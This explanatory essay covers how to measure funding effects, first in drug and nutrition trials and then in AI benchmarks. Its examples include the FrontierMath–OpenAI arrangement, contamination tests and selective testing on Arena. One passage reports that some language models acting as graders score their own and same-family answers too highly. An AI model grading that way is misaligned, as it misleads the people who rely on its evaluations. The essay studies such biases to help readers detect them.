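Few industries have had to open their files as the tobacco companies did, so researchers usually can't see what a sponsor intended. They can still gather many studies and check whether the sponsored ones favour the sponsor more often than comparable studies that others paid for. Such a difference is called a funding effect. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence in medicine since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of clinical trials.

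### How to measure a funding effect

The method resembles a medical study in which funding is the treatment.

1. Collect all the studies that address a similar question, using a search rule fixed beforehand.
2. Have one person record who paid for each study, without seeing the results.
3. Have another person record whether each result favours the sponsor's product, without seeing who paid.
4. Divide the share of favourable results among sponsored studies by the share among the others. This gives the risk ratio, which is 1 if funding makes no difference.
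5. Check whether the ratio stays above 1 when sponsored studies are compared only with independent studies of similar design.

Many researchers skip the first step and use whatever sample is convenient. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found an association between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

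Deciding who counts as a sponsor is also hard. A company may give a grant, supply free drugs or employ an author. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 30 studies of drug company funding and found that 11 did not define it. Some papers don't name a funder. One remedy is to repeat the analysis without those papers, as *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* did in examining reviews of artificially sweetened drinks.

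Whether a result is "favourable" is partly a matter of judgement, so two people often code it independently. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery trials, measures coders' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It treats values below 0.40 as weak and values of 0.80 or more as almost perfect. A high kappa doesn't replace blinding coders to the sponsor, because two coders who both know the sponsor can agree perfectly and share the same prejudice. The coders in Lexchin and colleagues' review were not blinded.

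Suppose there are 120 published comparisons between one developer's AI model and a rival. The developer paid for 60 of them, and its model won 48 (80%). Other people paid for the other 60, and the model won 33 (55%). The risk ratio is 0.80/0.55, or 1.45, so the developer-funded comparisons were 45% more likely to favour the developer.

To see how far chance could have moved this figure, one works with its natural logarithm, 0.375. The standard error of the logarithm is

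√(1/48 − 1/60 + 1/33 − 1/60) ≈ 0.133.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 0.113 to 0.636 on the log scale, which converts to a 95% confidence interval of about 1.12 to 1.89. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

This assumes that the 120 comparisons are independent, which AI comparisons often aren't. One paper may report the same two models on ten similar benchmarks, and a model that wins on one will probably win on the others. If the 120 comparisons carried only as much information as 60 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 1.0 to 2.1, and chance would be a much more plausible explanation.

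Hidden funding can also distort the ratio, usually by making it too small. Suppose ten of the "independent" comparisons had no funding statement, and the developer's model won eight of them. Without these ten, the model's win rate in independent comparisons falls to 25 of 50, and the risk ratio rises to 1.6.

### What reviews of drug trials found

Lexchin and colleagues made an early attempt to pool such studies, screening 3,351 titles and keeping 30 studies. They combined 18 comparisons from 15 of these and found that the odds of a result favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded research (odds ratio 4.05, 95% interval 2.98 to 5.51). None of the 13 studies that examined methods found that industry-funded studies used worse ones.

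Fourteen years later, Andreas Lundh and colleagues, including Lexchin and Bero, updated a larger review for Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* draws on 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
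|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found a drug effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. For harms, the interval is so wide that sponsorship might have done anything from reducing favourable results by a third to nearly tripling them.

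The two reviews may disagree much less than it appears from their headline figures, because the 2003 figure of 4.05 is an odds ratio and 1.27 is a risk ratio. If 70% of independent studies favour a product, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 90% of sponsored studies do, which is a risk ratio of 1.3. If 50% of independent studies favour it, about 80% of sponsored studies do, and the risk ratio is 1.6.

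Lundh and colleagues also compared how well sponsored and other trials were run. The two groups had a similar risk of bias in how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, meaning they more often kept people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the industry bias "cannot be explained by standard 'Risk of bias' assessments".

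Similar patterns have appeared outside medicine. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 interventional studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding. If the seven unfavourable results had been spread at random across the 35 studies, regardless of funding, the chance of all seven falling in the second group would be less than 1%.

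### Could sponsors just be picking winners?

A risk ratio can be above 1 without anyone having biased a study. A drug usually reaches a large trial only after laboratory work and smaller trials, and a company has little reason to pay for the large one if the early results are poor. Academics may be more willing to test an old drug or one that is unlikely to work. Sponsored products would then succeed more often because they were more promising to begin with.

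AI developers could produce the same pattern by paying for tests of what their models do best. Suppose the developer in the invented example built its model for coding. The model wins seven out of eight coding comparisons and half of all other comparisons, no matter who pays.

| Type of task | Developer-funded wins | Independent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 42 of 48 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Other tasks | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26 of 52 (50%) |
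| All | 48 of 60 (80%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The overall ratio is still 1.45, but within each type of task it is exactly 1. Every comparison is accurate, and a company looking for a coding model would reach the same answer from either column. But relying on the 80% figure would badly mislead someone who wanted help with legal documents. Whether to call this capture depends on why the developer paid mostly for coding tests, and we can't tell that from the numbers.

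Timing could have a similar effect. If a developer pays for comparisons when it launches a model, the rivals are likely to be several months old. Independent tests run later may include newer rivals, and the same model will then win less often.

Suppressed results can also produce the same totals. If the developer had run 27 more comparisons, lost them all and published none, its real record would be 48 wins in 87, or 55%, the same rate as in the independent comparisons. A checker can test the coding explanation by breaking the results down by task, but can find the missing 27 comparisons only with a complete list of the tests the developer ran.

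In medicine, some of the evidence is hard to explain by companies choosing to test better drugs. In the trials of olanzapine and risperidone, for example, the two makers can't both have chosen the better drug. Lundh and colleagues also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). A better drug should produce better results, but it shouldn't make researchers more likely to draw conclusions that their results don't support. But this estimate comes from only six papers.

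Design choices may explain another part. *Head-to-head RCTs and industry sponsor* (European Association of Science Editors, 2015) summarises an analysis of trials with at least 100 participants that compared treatments directly. Industry-sponsored trials systematically favoured the sponsor, and the tendency was stronger in non-inferiority trials, which need only show that a treatment is not much worse than its rival. A company that chooses this design sets itself an easier target, which it can meet honestly.

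One study in Lexchin and colleagues' review found no funding effect among HIV treatment trials monitored by the US National Institutes of Health. Only 11 of the 109 trials were industry-funded, so the study could easily have missed an effect, and it doesn't show that outside monitoring removes one.

Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. That goes somewhat beyond their data, since nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. The evidence for an association is good. Fields probably differ in how much of it comes from picking promising drugs and how much from weak comparison treatments, unpublished failures and generous conclusions.

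### Should funding count as a risk of bias?

This uncertainty led to a dispute within Cochrane. Its reviewers use a standard tool to rate a randomised trial's risk of bias from each of several sources, such as poor blinding, as low, unclear or high. In 2013 Lisa Bero argued that the tool should include funding as a standard item, and Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician, argued that it should not.

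*Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* collects published comments on the tool, including Bero's. She argued that funding fits the definition of bias, that there is empirical evidence of its effect, and that the tool's existing items don't capture it. Bero accepted that funding might overlap with other items, since risks of bias need not be mutually exclusive. She also thought her opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. And she pointed out that if companies had paid for all the trials of a drug, funding could have biased every one of them, with no independent trials to reveal it.

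Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that drug companies employ skilled people who follow detailed procedures, and that there is little evidence that their trials are more often flawed or fraudulent than others. In his view, the bias comes mainly from unreported outcomes, unpublished trials and the treatment chosen for comparison. If a company publishes only its successful trials, each one may be accurate, but their average will be biased because the failures are missing. He therefore wanted reviewers to assess this bias in the combined result.

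Sterne proposed that every Cochrane review display conflicts of interest and comment on them. If most of the evidence came from a company with a stake in the product, he wanted reviewers to search especially hard for unreported results and look closely at the rival treatments. He also recommended network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many treatments to estimate how they all compare, including pairs that no trial has tested directly. This makes it harder for a company to benefit from testing its product against a weak rival.

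Sterne seems to be right about individual results. In both versions of the invented example, all 60 developer-funded comparisons are accurate, so marking each one as biased would be a mistake. But Bero is right that a reviewer who checks them one at a time, finds nothing wrong and then trusts the total will miss the problem. Sterne's proposal also works only if reviewers do the extra searching, and for a long time many didn't record who had paid for the studies. *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019) cites a study of 151 Cochrane reviews in which only 46 (30%) reported how the trials were funded and 16 (11%) reported the trial authors' conflicts of interest.

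When reviewers did consider funding, they treated it inconsistently. Lundh and Hróbjartsson contrast two reviews of antidepressants. One found no substantial difference associated with industry funding. Its evidence varied in certainty, and it rated the certainty as moderate for most comparisons involving some drugs, such as escitalopram and citalopram. The other rated all of its 131 trials, including every industry-funded one, as having a high risk of bias, and called the quality of the evidence very low.

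TACIT is meant to make such judgements more consistent by separating concern about a conflict from a finding of bias. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe how 20 experts developed it in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. Reviewers answer a series of questions about the trial's funders and its main academic researchers, then decide whether there is "notable concern" about the trial as a whole. They separately record whether they had enough information to decide, so that a trial that doesn't report its funding isn't assumed to be independent.

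A reviewer can then recalculate the overall result without the trials that raise notable concern, or compare those trials with the rest. Neither analysis helps much if nearly every trial raises concern, the situation Bero had in mind. The tool is also very new. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers reviewers an unpublished version, with a manuscript planned for early 2026, and its developers presented it in a Cochrane webinar that February.

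### What researchers have measured in AI

Most clinical trial reports name their funders, which makes them fairly easy to sort by funder. AI papers name theirs less consistently, so researchers have had to look for other signs of industry ties.

*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searches the acknowledgements of papers from three large conferences for company names. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) classifies the affiliations of authors in natural language processing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* counts company-funded papers at ten top AI conferences. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traces authors' recent jobs, grants and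 joint papers with Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, including any the authors had not mentioned.

| Source | Papers examined | Tie counted | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and Meding | 10,772 from 2015–2019 | Acknowledgement of a company in a university-only paper | 15–20% of university-only papers |
| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | About 49,800 from 1998–2022 | Company funding | Under 2% around 2015, over 11% in 2020 |
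| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 from 2000–2024 | At least one author at a company | 28% overall, over a third in 2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals | Recent job, grant or joint paper | 49% |

The shares differ partly because they measure different kinds of ties. Bosten and Kleinberg count a paper written entirely by Google employees as a conflict, although readers can see at once where the authors work. They don't count a university researcher's company grant unless someone on the paper also lists a company affiliation.

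None of these four studies tests whether papers with ties reach more favourable findings. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest testing this by comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would be better than comparing different people, because companies may hire researchers who already agree with them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closer by looking at topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Companies steering attention from their products to their users would produce this pattern. But the researchers whom companies like to work with might also simply prefer experiments on sharing false headlines. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry changed anyone's priorities.

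Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that the ties were concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Editors with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the researchers calculate that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among authors, editors and reviewers. This figure is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named and may not be typical.

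Researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. They recorded which models and datasets each paper used and which earlier results it tried to beat. Eighty-seven papers used at least one pretrained model, and companies had made nearly all such models. Most of the cited works from 2022 in every category came from industry.

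Aitken and colleagues call this at least three times the expected level, because they put industry's share of papers in the field that year at 13.3%. That baseline looks too low. Bosten and Kleinberg put the share for 2022 at 36%, and 44 of Aitken and colleagues' own 100 papers had an author from industry. Against either figure, industry's share of the important citations would be only modestly higher than expected. The papers do depend on company models, but that tie doesn't show that their findings are biased.

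The same survey includes a rare comparison of industry and academic results. Among papers that claimed a new best score, industry's average relative improvement over the previous best was more than twice academia's, but industry had no such advantage in absolute improvement. Its relative lead came from tasks on which earlier scores were low, where adding the same number of points is a larger relative gain. Raising a score from 10 to 20 is a gain of 100%, while raising one from 80 to 90 is a gain of 12.5%. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether funding shifts results, since a well-equipped company lab could make larger improvements without any bias.

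*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites work by Mai and Liang (2024) showing that third-party tests often give substantially lower scores than developers report. This is closer to what a test for a funding effect needs, because it concerns the results themselves. But developers often use non-standard prompts, which may bring out abilities that a standard test misses. A gap could therefore mean that the developer inflated its model's score or that the third-party test understated the model's abilities.

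Automated grading can favour a developer too, even if nobody intends it. *Play Favorites* (2025) tests language models that grade other models' answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality of the answers justified, and GPT and Claude graders also tended to favour other models from the same family. Llama and Mistral graders showed no such family bias. If developers graded sponsored comparisons with their own models, this bias could look like an effect of funding.

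Nobody appears to have tested whether funding shifts AI benchmark results, though the search for such studies was limited. The most informative data would be comparisons of the same two models, some paid for by one developer and some by the other. If each model won when its own developer paid, the developers couldn't both have had the better model. Researchers could then rerun the conflicting comparisons, changing the prompts, grader and task selection one at a time to find which one reversed the result.

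## Checking who paid for a benchmark, who designed it and who saw the answers

A funding effect shows up only across many studies, but buyers and officials often have to judge a single benchmark. They can do this by checking the terms of the funder's contract, which tasks were included, which settings and rival models the testers used, who could see the questions and answers, and who ran the test. An interested party can tilt the result at any of these points, though most choices that would tilt it can also have an innocent explanation. The makers of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, have publicly explained many of their decisions, so it is a useful example.

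### Funding and contract terms

The terms of the funding matter as well as the funder's name, because a contract can give the funder ownership of the questions, a veto over publication, or control over when the public learns of the funding. A funder who wanted to steer the result could use these rights to bury a bad score or make a good one look independent. But these rights can also have an ordinary explanation, since companies routinely own work they commission and keep unreleased products secret, and a small organisation that needs money may accept their usual terms.

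In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark of new, unpublished problems that would typically take a specialist hours to solve. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement Epoch published in January 2025, describes its agreement with OpenAI, which it reached after approaching several potential funders. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3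 model.

OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper included the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from this acknowledgement that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

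Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. In January 2025 a contractor on the project, posting on the forum LessWrong as meemi, complained that Epoch had not told contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems, and meemi thought most of them expected the answers to stay private. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

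Epoch's formal statement a few days later was less favourable to Epoch. The contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't publicly name OpenAI. Epoch AI's director admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. The contract therefore explains why the public didn't know for about six weeks, but it doesn't explain why so many contributors weren't told.

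### Choice of tasks

A funder who can choose a benchmark's tasks can influence the result without changing any scores. Suppose an honest tester measures two models on four types of work.

| Type of task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 75% |
| Legal documents | 60% | 75% |
| Customer letters | 65% | 80% |
| Average of all four | 75% | 77.5% |
| Average without customer letters | 78.3% | 76.7% |

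B wins on the full set. If A's developer pays for a benchmark that leaves out customer letters, A wins, even though every score is accurate. A leads by 10 points on coding and mathematics and trails by 15 points on the other two types of task, so it wins whenever coding and mathematics make up more than 60% of the test (10 × 0.6 = 15 × 0.4). A checker can look for this by recalculating the average with each type of task left out in turn. A buyer can also weight the types by how often they come up in their own work.

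When a test is lopsided for innocent reasons, it is often because some tasks are much easier to grade. Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, includes only unsolved problems from research mathematics for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this skews the set towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at problems of this kind. When Epoch released the pilot version, it also listed reasons it might later discount an AI solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Listing them early makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to suit whoever wins.

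A developer may also write the whole test itself. OpenAI publishes FrontierScience, a benchmark of olympiad-level and research-level science questions, and its own GPT-5.2 came first at launch, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because older tests were becoming too easy, which is plausible, since GPT-5.2 already scored 92% on GPQA, a widely used set of difficult science questions. But a developer knows what its models are good at and has all the answers to a test it wrote. If it throws out every question its current model gets right, however, the test will be unusually hard for that model. Coming first is therefore weak evidence of steering, and a better check is whether the same model also leads on science tests that other people wrote.

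A funder could also steer a benchmark's corrections by having its maker look for errors only where the funder's model had failed. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 engagements with OpenAI. Still, so many problems were faulty that a thorough revision was clearly necessary.

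An earlier correction shows why the procedure is better evidence of favoritism than the outcome. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch regraded models' existing answers to one problem and, for the other, reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, whoever had made it. Only OpenAI's models' scores rose, because they were the ones that got the problems right.

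### Baselines and settings

A score also depends on how much computing power testers allow and which harness they use, meaning the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. For example, the Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning benchmark, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

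A developer could steer a comparison by reporting its own model's score with the best harness and its rivals' scores with the standard one. But developers know best how to get good work out of their models, and customers may well use the same tools, so both of Astra's scores are informative. The comparison becomes unfair only if the rivals get neither the same harness nor the same time and money to build their own.

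A model can score badly just because its answers are in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI, which ran the test, explains that answers in the wrong format got no points. In the same notes, Epoch's average for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 55%, compared with a reported score of 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't identify them because testers often don't publish their prompts.

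Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 launch announcement for Astra. Astra's score on Tier 4 of the revised FrontierMath stayed at 97.6%, while the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours and was back up to 83% the next day. The private part of Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so the fall corresponds to only four problems (from 36 solved to 32).

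OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the other changes support this, including revisions that raised two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare benchmark. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so helps their marketing.

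On OpenAI's own test, Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on the model doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether such a change is noise. The margin of error for a measured rate of 4.2% is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 items and about 4 points with 100.

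Differences in settings also make the FrontierMath scores hard to compare. In April 2025 Epoch published its own results for the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap between this score and OpenAI's 25% as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks more closely. The gap isn't good evidence of cheating, though, because several things had changed at once. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI, who said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. The public model probably had less. Epoch also used a different harness and a newer set of 290 problems, whereas OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

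The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% with Epoch's 11%. To measure how much of such a gap comes from settings, someone would have to run the same model on the same problems with each set of settings.

### Access to the questions and answers

A developer that has the questions can train a model on them. Less obviously, its staff can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score, or pay people to write practice problems of the same type. A company may also have an innocent reason to want access, such as testing an unreleased model without letting outsiders use it. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed not to train on FrontierMath, but only verbally. Some readers of meemi's post urged Besiroglu to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much,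 because it was unclear how anyone would check.

The main defence of OpenAI and Epoch is that nobody cheated, although they failed to disclose the arrangement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version to announce. Besiroglu added that developers benefit from having tests their models haven't seen. If they trained on the test, they would lose a good way to measure their own progress.

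Critics were not reassured. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer disputed Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. He argued that in a winner-take-all market, a lie has to work only until the company is ahead. He also thought the held-out set was nearly worthless, because OpenAI would have the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

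Romer is right that withholding only the solutions is weak protection. But the motive and opportunity he describes are not evidence that OpenAI did anything with the problems. Comparing a model's scores on the problems whose answers OpenAI has with its scores on the rest gives better evidence.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, and Epoch had withheld the solutions to the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. The gap of about 10 percentage points is what one would expect if access had helped, but it isn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the true advantage could be zero or quite large. With only 53 withheld problems, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant.

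In Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48, which meets Romer's objection for those 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% and 50%, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access. Testing other companies' models on the same two groups would help check this. If a rival that has seen neither group also does 30 points better on the withheld problems, a similar gap for OpenAI's model would be little evidence of whether access helped.

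Astra's score of 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, is harder to explain by leaked answers. Epoch had withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI and removed seven problems from the tier in the 2026 revision, so at least 13 of the withheld ones should remain. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to them, Astra solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never seen.

One way outsiders can test for contamination without a held-out set is to write new questions after the model's training data ends and see whether its score drops, as GPT-4's did on programming contest problems. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or a drop isn't evidence of contamination. This test also misses a developer who has trained heavily on the same type of question, because that raises the old and new scores alike. Another problem is that the answer to a new question may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved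 a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. FrontierMath's rules allow this kind of search, but the solution is weaker evidence of the model's ability to reason than the author intended.

Another approach is to reword the questions or change the numbers in them. A model that has memorised an answer will often keep giving it when it is no longer correct. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too, so it probably did not simply recall the answer. But rewording can miss a model that learned the method from a leaked solution and can apply it to variants. It can also raise a false alarm if the new wording is confusing.

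Order tests look for signs that a model was trained on the benchmark file itself. The order of questions in a file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the original order no higher a probability than any other. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its original order with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 99 random reorderings. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the original has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. It also misses contamination if the developer shuffled or paraphrased the questions before training.

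Rewording and order tests check for signs of memorisation, so they can easily miss a developer who never trains on the questions but uses the scores to choose which version of a model to keep. Detecting this requires questions that the developer has never been able to run.

### Who runs the test, and who owns it

A developer that runs its own test can stop when it likes the result and choose whether to publish it. It may also be the only party able to test a model before release. A test run by an outsider is better evidence, even if the developer pays for it, as long as the tester may publish whatever it finds. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept full control over publication, and reported an unflattering score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong.

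In June 2025 Epoch promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, name the funders at release and tell all contributors who was paying. It has largely kept these promises with Open Problems, which it owns outright. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot. Leaked answers are also much less of a concern, because nobody knew the answers when the problems were added. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions, and has committed to offering it uniformly and never exclusively. Equal terms are clearly fairer than the original deal, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the full benchmark launched in July 2026, so for the time being it still had an advantage in practising on the test.

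Epoch still has conflicts of interest, which it discloses. Its largest listed grants come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. It also lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. The original FrontierMath remains in use, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it.

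A benchmark maker's ownership can also change after the benchmark comes out. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, appeared in January 2025. One of its two makers was the data seller Scale AI, whose customers have included Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to the *Scale AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). He has stayed on Scale's board, according to Komo's *AI data infrastructure*, a business directory.

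Meta therefore owns almost half of a company that helped write a test for Meta's models and its rivals' models. Sacra's *Meta's acquihire-style Scale deal avoids scrutiny* describes the stake as non-voting, which limits Meta's formal power, but Wang's two roles could still give Meta influence. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) noted that other AI companies might hesitate to share data with a firm so close to Meta.

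Scale and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, published the exam about five months before the deal, so they can't have chosen the original questions to please Meta as a shareholder. (Meta may already have been a customer, but so were its competitors.) Scale also sells training data, and this older conflict of interest may matter more, because Scale could sell its customers practice material that resembles the test. That possibility isn't evidence that the scores are biased.

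For Humanity's Last Exam, a checker would want to know who at Scale can read any unpublished questions, whether Wang or anyone else at Meta can read them, and who approves changes to the question set. If Scale revises the exam, comparing all the models' scores on the old and new versions would show whether Meta's models gained more than the others. The checker could also compare how models from Scale's customers and other models score on the exam and on difficult tests that Scale had no part in. If the customers' models do unusually well only on the exam that Scale helped to write, the checker would next examine the data Scale sold those customers.

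## Checking a leaderboard for selective testing and reporting

A developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, even on a leaderboard based on votes, which has no answer key to leak because visitors write new requests every day. It can also announce only the benchmarks on which its model did well. The makers of antidepressants similarly left failed trials unpublished. Outsiders can estimate how much private testing could have raised a score, and they can often run the missing benchmarks themselves.

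### How votes become ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model has a strength, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are their strengths. If these are 3 and 2, A should win 60% of the votes. A third model that loses to B 60% of the time has a strength of 4/3, so A should beat it 69% of the time, even if the two never meet. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Arena reports them on a scale like the one for chess players, where a 70-point lead means winning 60% of votes and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4%.

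Ratings based on few votes are noisy. If a model gets 1,200 votes, slightly more than Arena's minimum, against equally good opponents, the standard error of its win rate is about 1.4 percentage points, or 10 rating points. An error of that size can move the model past several rivals on a crowded leaderboard. Arena therefore now shows a "rank spread", the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have.

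### Llama 4 and private testing

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different, experimental version of the model took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had customised that version to appeal to people. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that visitors had voted on and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

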